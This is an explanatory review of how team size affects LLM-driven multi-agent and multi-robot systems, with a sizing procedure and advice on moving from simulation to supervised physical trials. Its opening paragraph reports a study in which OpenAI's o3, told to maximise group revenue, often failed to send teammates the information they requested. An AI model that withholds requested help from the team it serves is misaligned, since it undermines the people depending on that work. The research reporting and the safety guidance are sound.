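A capable model can also be an unhelpful teammate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a text game where each agent needs information that others hold. Agents lose nothing by sharing, and the instructions tell them all to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the score of a scripted team, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. o3 reached 95% when a program answered all requests automatically, but only 15% when a program made the requests and o3 just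 had to answer them. It could do its own part of the job but often failed to send what its teammates had asked for. Across eight models, general ability hardly predicted the result. The study used only teams of ten, so it can't show how the problem grows with team size, and all eight models date from 2025. Nobody has published results across team sizes for the strongest models of late 2026 in an embodied setting, so this explanation remains open.

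An overloaded leader can also explain why a particular team peaks early, but not why adding agents generally stops helping. The leader's load grows with the team while each worker's stays the same, and household teams with a leader stopped improving at a smaller size than broadcast teams. In SILO-BENCH, an agent that spontaneously took the lead made results worse on the all-to-all tasks because it received more data than it could handle. But broadcast and silent teams, which had no leader, also declined, and COOP²'s clearest gains from extra agents came in teams with a leader.

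The last explanation is the most mundane, which is that the tasks had no work for the extra agents. Two objects occupy at most two carriers. No resource in COOP² needs more than three agents, so a team of six has to split into groups and find enough to do for both. The distributed-systems study expresses the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel, n agents can speed it up by a factor of at most

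1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the job is parallel, 1.7 times if 50% is, and 1.2 times if 20% is. Mieczkowski and colleagues found larger speedups on more parallel jobs, but even on the most parallel ones, teams generally stayed below the limit.

A lack of work explains a plateau well, but it explains a decline only if the idle agents also do some harm, for instance by using up a shared budget or getting in the way. If they did, the household tasks with two objects should have suffered first, since three of the five agents had nothing to carry, but the larger model's five-agent teams completed all 16 of those tasks.

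As agents are added, performance levels off mostly because there is too little work to divide among them and the budget is fixed. Performance falls when agents conflict or wait for one another, and the decline starts earlier when they reason poorly about space or their leaders are overloaded.

### What larger teams do better

Larger teams can finish tasks sooner even when adding agents lowers the success rate, which matters in a real building. In the household tests, all agents act in the same round, so a lone agent may need up to 60 rounds to use its 60 actions, while a team of five uses them in 12. Five Qwen3-VL-32B agents completed 74% of the tasks within 12 rounds, compared with 58% for one agent within 60. If rounds take equally long, the team of five achieved its higher success rate in at most a fifth of the time allowed to the single agent. Similarly, four agents completed 84% of the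 tasks within 15 rounds, while two completed 80% within 30. In practice, a round lasts until the slowest agent has chosen its action, so the advantage in minutes would be somewhat smaller.

Larger teams' completion rates also fell less as tasks became more complex. A lone Qwen3-VL-32B agent completed 82% of the tasks with two or three objects and 39% of those with six or seven, a drop of 43 points. A team of four dropped by 24 points, from 94% to 70%. But most of the gain on the largest tasks came from adding the second agent, which raised completion from 39% to 65%.

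Liu and colleagues also report that success on seven-object tasks nearly doubled for both models. The larger model's successes rose from 5 of 13 tasks with one agent to 9 of 12 with four. The smaller model's rose from one task to two, which is too small a change to support a conclusion.

Some jobs need a minimum number of agents, such as moving a block that takes three to move. A spare agent can also replace one that is late or lacks the right tool. Large teams can work when the design suits them, as in the 2023 tests of hybrid planning with up to 32 robots. On SILO-BENCH's collecting tasks, where the work divides cleanly and the answers are easy to combine, DeepSeek-V3.1 still scored 41% with 100 agents.

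### A procedure for picking a size

1. **Find the smallest possible team.** Look for the task that needs the most agents at once, and for areas or actions that only certain agents can reach or perform. If a block needs three pushers, start at three.

2. **Estimate the largest useful team.** Divide the total work by the length of the longest chain of jobs that have to happen in order. If there are 60 minutes of work and the longest chain takes 20, more than three agents can't finish any sooner. Add agents beyond that number only as spares, or to search more places at once.

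3. **Test with the budget that is scarce in the real job.** If the job has no such limit, test each size with the same total number of actions and then with the same allowance for each agent. Should a decline appear only under the shared total, the agents themselves are probably cooperating well enough.

4. **Test one, two and four agents before anything else, if the task allows it.** Use the same maps for every size. For a job with a finishing time T(n), calculate the excess

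   T(n) − T(1)/n

   which is the time beyond a perfect split. If it grows about 1.5 times between two agents and four, the likely cause is work that the agents can't divide. If it triples, the cost grows with each added agent, as in the mild version of the toy model. A sixfold increase means that the cost grows with the number of pairs, and a team much larger than four is unlikely to pay off. Real data will be noisier than this and may mix all three patterns.

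5. **Try to move the peak before accepting it.** Assign the jobs in advance, give each agent its own area, or let an agent reserve an object before it walks there. If duplicate grabs disappear and the larger team improves, the limit was in the design. If nothing changes, check whether the extra agents had any work to do.

6. **Take the smallest team that performs about as well as the best one.** For Qwen3-VL-32B in the household tests, two agents completed 77 tasks, three completed 80 and four completed 81. Differences of this size are well within chance, so a team of two is the sensible choice unless speed matters or agents often fail. If speed does matter, the same numbers favour four.

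7. **Confirm the choice on new maps, and repeat the test when something important changes.** A new model, a larger building or a job with more objects can all shift the best size. A short test with one agent fewer and one agent more than the current team is usually enough to notice.

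## Taking a team from simulation to real robots

Nearly all the evidence on larger teams comes from simulators. In the twelve multi-robot systems that Li and colleagues compare in their survey, physical tests typically used two to eight robots, and none clearly used more than ten. The number of robots doesn't show how much of the coordination a language model did. In one of these systems, FlockGPT, eight small drones flew in formation, but the language model only described the formation's shape once, in advance. In another, LLM-Flock, the program called a model in every planning cycle to steer five drones. When assessing a physical trial, it therefore helps to know what the model decided and what people or ordinary software supplied.

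### Eight robots in a model chemical plant

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, built a model industrial plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. Two drones, four wheeled robots and two legged robots had to deal with four fires, three injured people and a leaking tank. Three operators with tablets supervised the robots. The team completed all 8 tasks, made up of 33 subtasks, in ten minutes.

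Planning passed through five stages:

1. An image-recognition network found the fires, casualties and equipment, and operators could correct its labels.
2. A planner based on temporal logic put the tasks in order and divided them among three groups of robots. It ran six times.
3. A language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote about three possible plans for each task, using a similar case from a library of emergency procedures. It ran 17 times, and the operators spent about 14 seconds per task working with it.
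4. An optimisation program chose among the plans and assigned the subtasks to robots, which took half a second.
5. Standard navigation software steered the robots around obstacles. A motion-capture system, which uses cameras to track markers on each robot, helped them locate themselves.

The language model determined how to do a job, such as putting out an electrical fire, but not which job came first or which robot did it.

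### How temporal logic limits the plans

Linear temporal logic adds a few symbols for time to ordinary logic. □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". Experts used it to write the plant's emergency rules, many of which have this form:

□(event seen → ◇ response done)

In words, whenever the robots see the event, they must respond to it at some point. The rule for an electrical fire also has an order:

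electrical fire → inspect ∧ ◇(cut power ∧ ◇ extinguish)

The robots must inspect the fire, later cut the power, and then extinguish the fire. Read strictly, though, this formula doesn't forbid a robot from also spraying the fire before the power is off. That takes a second rule:

(¬extinguish) U cut power

A program turns the rules into an automaton, which is a set of states joined by permitted steps. For the electrical fire, the states could be "seen", "inspected", "power off" and "fire out". The planner searches only for sequences that follow the permitted steps and end in an accepting state, where the mission has met the rules. In the trial, it put rescues first and major fires second, then scheduled work on the minor fires and the tank repair in parallel. The language model worked on one task at a time within this order, so a mistake in its plan could make a rescue fail but couldn't move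 a fire ahead of the rescue.

During the mission, the program uses the same automaton to track finished tasks. If no path to an accepting state remains, the program can report that the mission can no longer satisfy the rules.

The guarantee is limited because "eventually" sets no deadline, so a rescue an hour late would still satisfy the rule. Seven minutes into the trial, a wheeled robot fighting a fire found an injured person. Its group couldn't perform rescues, so the planner gave the task to another group, which finished fighting its own fire first and began the rescue 70 seconds after the discovery. Rescues apparently took priority over waiting tasks but didn't interrupt tasks already under way.

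The logic also doesn't check whether the labels it receives are correct, so a plan based on a wrong label can satisfy every rule and still fail. In another of the paper's examples, the recognition software labeled disinfectant as a fire extinguisher until an operator corrected it.

### How much the operators contributed

With the real robots, each operator intervened about 16 times in ten minutes, for a total of about 48 interventions, or six per task. In a simulated mission with 40 robots, a single operator intervened 140 times over 41 tasks, or 3.4 times per task. The real team needed more human input per task, but the two missions also differed in other ways.

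The physical trial had eight robots and three operators, or fewer than three robots per operator on average. Chen, Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that people's performance can drop substantially when they supervise more than about three, so the trial doesn't show that their system raises this limit. Operators did find the work easier with the system, rating their workload 3.3, down from 7.5 with fully manual control.

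The operators also contributed to the 100% success rate that Chen, Zhu and colleagues report on hardware. When the researchers removed human checks of the plans in a separate test, the average number of finished tasks fell from 98 to 57.

It also isn't evidence that these robots could fight a real fire. According to the paper, actions such as fetching water require abilities that current robots lack, because legged robots struggle to handle equipment on rough ground and drones can't carry much. To seal the leaking tank, an operator selected a preprogrammed "fix" movement, which a legged robot performed with its foot.

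### Three arms, and several pairs

In *IMR-LLM*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) had three industrial arms place workpieces on conveyor belts. An expert first spent about 15 minutes writing a description of the robots, machines and workpieces. The language model used this description to list the necessary operations, choose an arm for each, and put the operations on each workpiece in order.

A scheduling program, rather than the language model, resolved conflicts between workpieces. If one arm had to move two workpieces, the program recorded that the operations couldn't overlap, then ran them in the order the model had listed them. The language model also assembled the arms' control program from pre-built skills, and the researchers checked the result in simulation before any arm moved.

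Leaving the schedule to ordinary code greatly improved results in simulation. On the hardest tasks, with up to seven robots and 24 operations, GPT-4o succeeded 68% of the time with the scheduling program and 0% when it wrote the whole order itself. Su, Xu and colleagues report a correct run on the real arms but no success rate for them. The system had no feedback during execution, so the planner could not have detected a slipped workpiece.

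The physical trial of IndoorR2X used two moving robots in three rooms. Yang, Teotia and colleagues placed the targets out of the robots' sight. The targets were a shopping bag and a third robot, which stood beside a robot dog, so photographs of the trial show four robots, but only two worked as a team. As in the simulated homes, the pair could use fixed cameras, in this case two webcams, to locate the targets. The paper reports no success rate or times for this trial, so the trial shows only that the set-up can work.

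*CoPlanVLM* (2026) also reports results for a pair of small wheeled robots. GPT-4o planned their paths from an overhead camera image, while motion capture tracked the robots and a lab computer sent them speed commands. The robots completed 15 of 18 trials (83%). When the researchers judged plans made from real images without driving the robots, the success rate was 81%. In the three failed trials, the model had missed an obstacle or left part of an area uncovered. A person checking the plans before the robots moved could have caught all three mistakes, since they were visible in the plans.

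In *Heave-Ho* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), humanoid robots carry large objects together. A small vision-language model on the leader's side uses the leader's camera to pick the next team skill, such as lifting, stepping or turning. The leader speaks the command aloud, and the other robots recognise it through their microphones. All the robots start the skill at the next slot on a shared schedule, so small differences in when they hear the command don't matter. Learned controllers then adjust balance and movement 50 times per second.

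To train the model for real tasks, people chose the skills in 24 runs of each task. In a comparison of planners, the trained model completed 43 of 50 long tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, without this training, completed 21 and took about 120 times as long per decision. The paper's benchmark includes teams of up to ten, but it covers both simulation and hardware, so it doesn't show that a team of ten physical robots works. In one of the tasks on real hardware, two robots get through a narrow door with one walking forwards and the other backwards.

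*HEROIC* (Chauhan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a drone and a legged robot that search for people and coordinate in plain language, but only in simulation.

| System | Real robots acting as a team | Largest simulated team | Result on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | 8 | 40 | all tasks completed, with operators' help |
| Su, Xu and colleagues | 3 | 7 | no success rate |
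| Yang, Teotia and colleagues | 2 | 6 | no success rate |
| *CoPlanVLM* | 2 | – | 15 of 18 trials |
| Chauhan and colleagues | 0 | 2 | – |

### Many robots with the same software

Many robots can share a control model without working together. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports tests on 25 physical robots of several commercial types. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions directly into movements, controlled the robots in tabletop tasks while their bases stayed fixed. The experiment tested whether one model can control different bodies. It didn't test coordination, because the tasks didn't require one robot to respond to another.

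Company videos of several robots working side by side may not show whether any robot's next action depended on what another had done, whether a language model chose that action, or whether a person was steering. A simple test is to pause one robot halfway through its job. If the others carry on exactly as before, they were probably following separate programs or a fixed script.

### What simulation hides

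Li and colleagues know of few studies that compare the same language-model task in simulation and on hardware. Even when a paper reports both, the conditions can differ. Heave-Ho's simulated runs start from a wide range of positions, while its real runs start close to a standard one. The success rates could therefore be similar even if the real robots would do worse than the simulated ones from the same starting positions.

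Occasional failures add up over a long job. If each of 33 subtasks worked 95% of the time and the team couldn't retry, it would complete the whole job in 18% of runs. One independent retry per subtask would raise that to 92%. A simulator in which grasps always succeed gives the team no reason to check or retry.

A simulator can also provide perfect positions. Motion capture is nearly as accurate in a laboratory, so the trials in the model plant and with *CoPlanVLM* left much of the problem of estimating positions untested. An ordinary building has no motion capture. In HEROIC's simulated tests, the median error in locating an object more than 10 metres away was 10 to 18 metres, enough to send a teammate to the wrong building. Sensors can also fail in less predictable ways outdoors. Li and colleagues describe a field test in which wind-blown leaves disrupted a robot's laser scanner.

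Lost messages matter more as teams grow. Suppose every agent broadcasts one message to the rest of the team, and each recipient has an independent 2% chance of missing it. Every message reaches every recipient 96% of the time in a pair, 89% in a team of three and 55% in a team of six. Chen, Zhu and colleagues assume constant contact. Their main text places the language model on the operators' tablets, but the supplement describes the tablets as remote screens for a central workstation. In that arrangement, a network failure would cut the operators off from the planner.

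Delay is dangerous when a robot keeps moving while it waits for an answer. Planning in the model plant took 21.6 seconds on average, and a robot moving at half a metre per second travels almost 11 metres in that time. Collision avoidance therefore belongs in ordinary code, as do the fast decisions in a forest fire. HEROIC's language model handles strategy and messages over seconds or minutes, while ordinary code checks the robots' progress every second. In an early version where the language model also controlled the final approach, half the failures involved a robot that stopped within five metres of the target but didn't reach it.

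A more detailed simulator can reveal some of these problems. Chauhan and colleagues also ran a simplified version of their rescue task, in which robots couldn't get stuck or struggle to enter a building. A plain back-and-forth search succeeded in 66% of the simplified runs but only 10% of the detailed ones.

### From the simulator to a supervised trial

The stopping distance of a robot on the ground is roughly

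d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 70 centimetres to stop. At 0.5 m/s it needs 23. Two robots driving towards each other need the sum of their stopping distances.

A cautious procedure would be:

1. Add faults to the simulator. Use response times from real model calls, drop some messages, shift the robots' position estimates and make some grasps fail. Continue until the team either recovers from each fault or stops safely.
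2. Run the planner on images from the real site while the robots stand still. Have a person compare each plan with the room, looking for missed obstacles and impossible jobs.
3. Test each robot alone at low speed. Measure how often each skill works and how far the robot travels after a stop command.
4. Put limits on speed, force and permitted area into the robots' own controllers, where the language model can't change them. Li and colleagues also suggest cutting commands down to the robots' physical limits. The safe values depend on the robot, its tool and the site, so they should come from a risk assessment. Halving the speed cuts a moving robot's kinetic energy to a quarter.
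5. Give one person a control that stops every robot, over a connection that doesn't depend on the planner or its network. This person shouldn't also be correcting plans on a tablet. Each robot should go into a safe state by itself if it loses contact. A wheeled robot can brake, but a drone has to hover or land, and robots that share a load have to keep holding it. Heave-Ho's robots hold their pose when no new command arrives. Test the stop before every session, including with the planner's network switched off.
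6. Run two robots first and then the full team, with no bystanders in the area. Require a person's approval for every plan. Leave handovers and shared loads until the robots can reliably move around each other.
7. Drop the approval step only for jobs that the team has repeatedly done correctly. Record every intervention and its reason, and report the number per task next to the success rate. If that number doesn't fall with practice, a larger team will need more operators.
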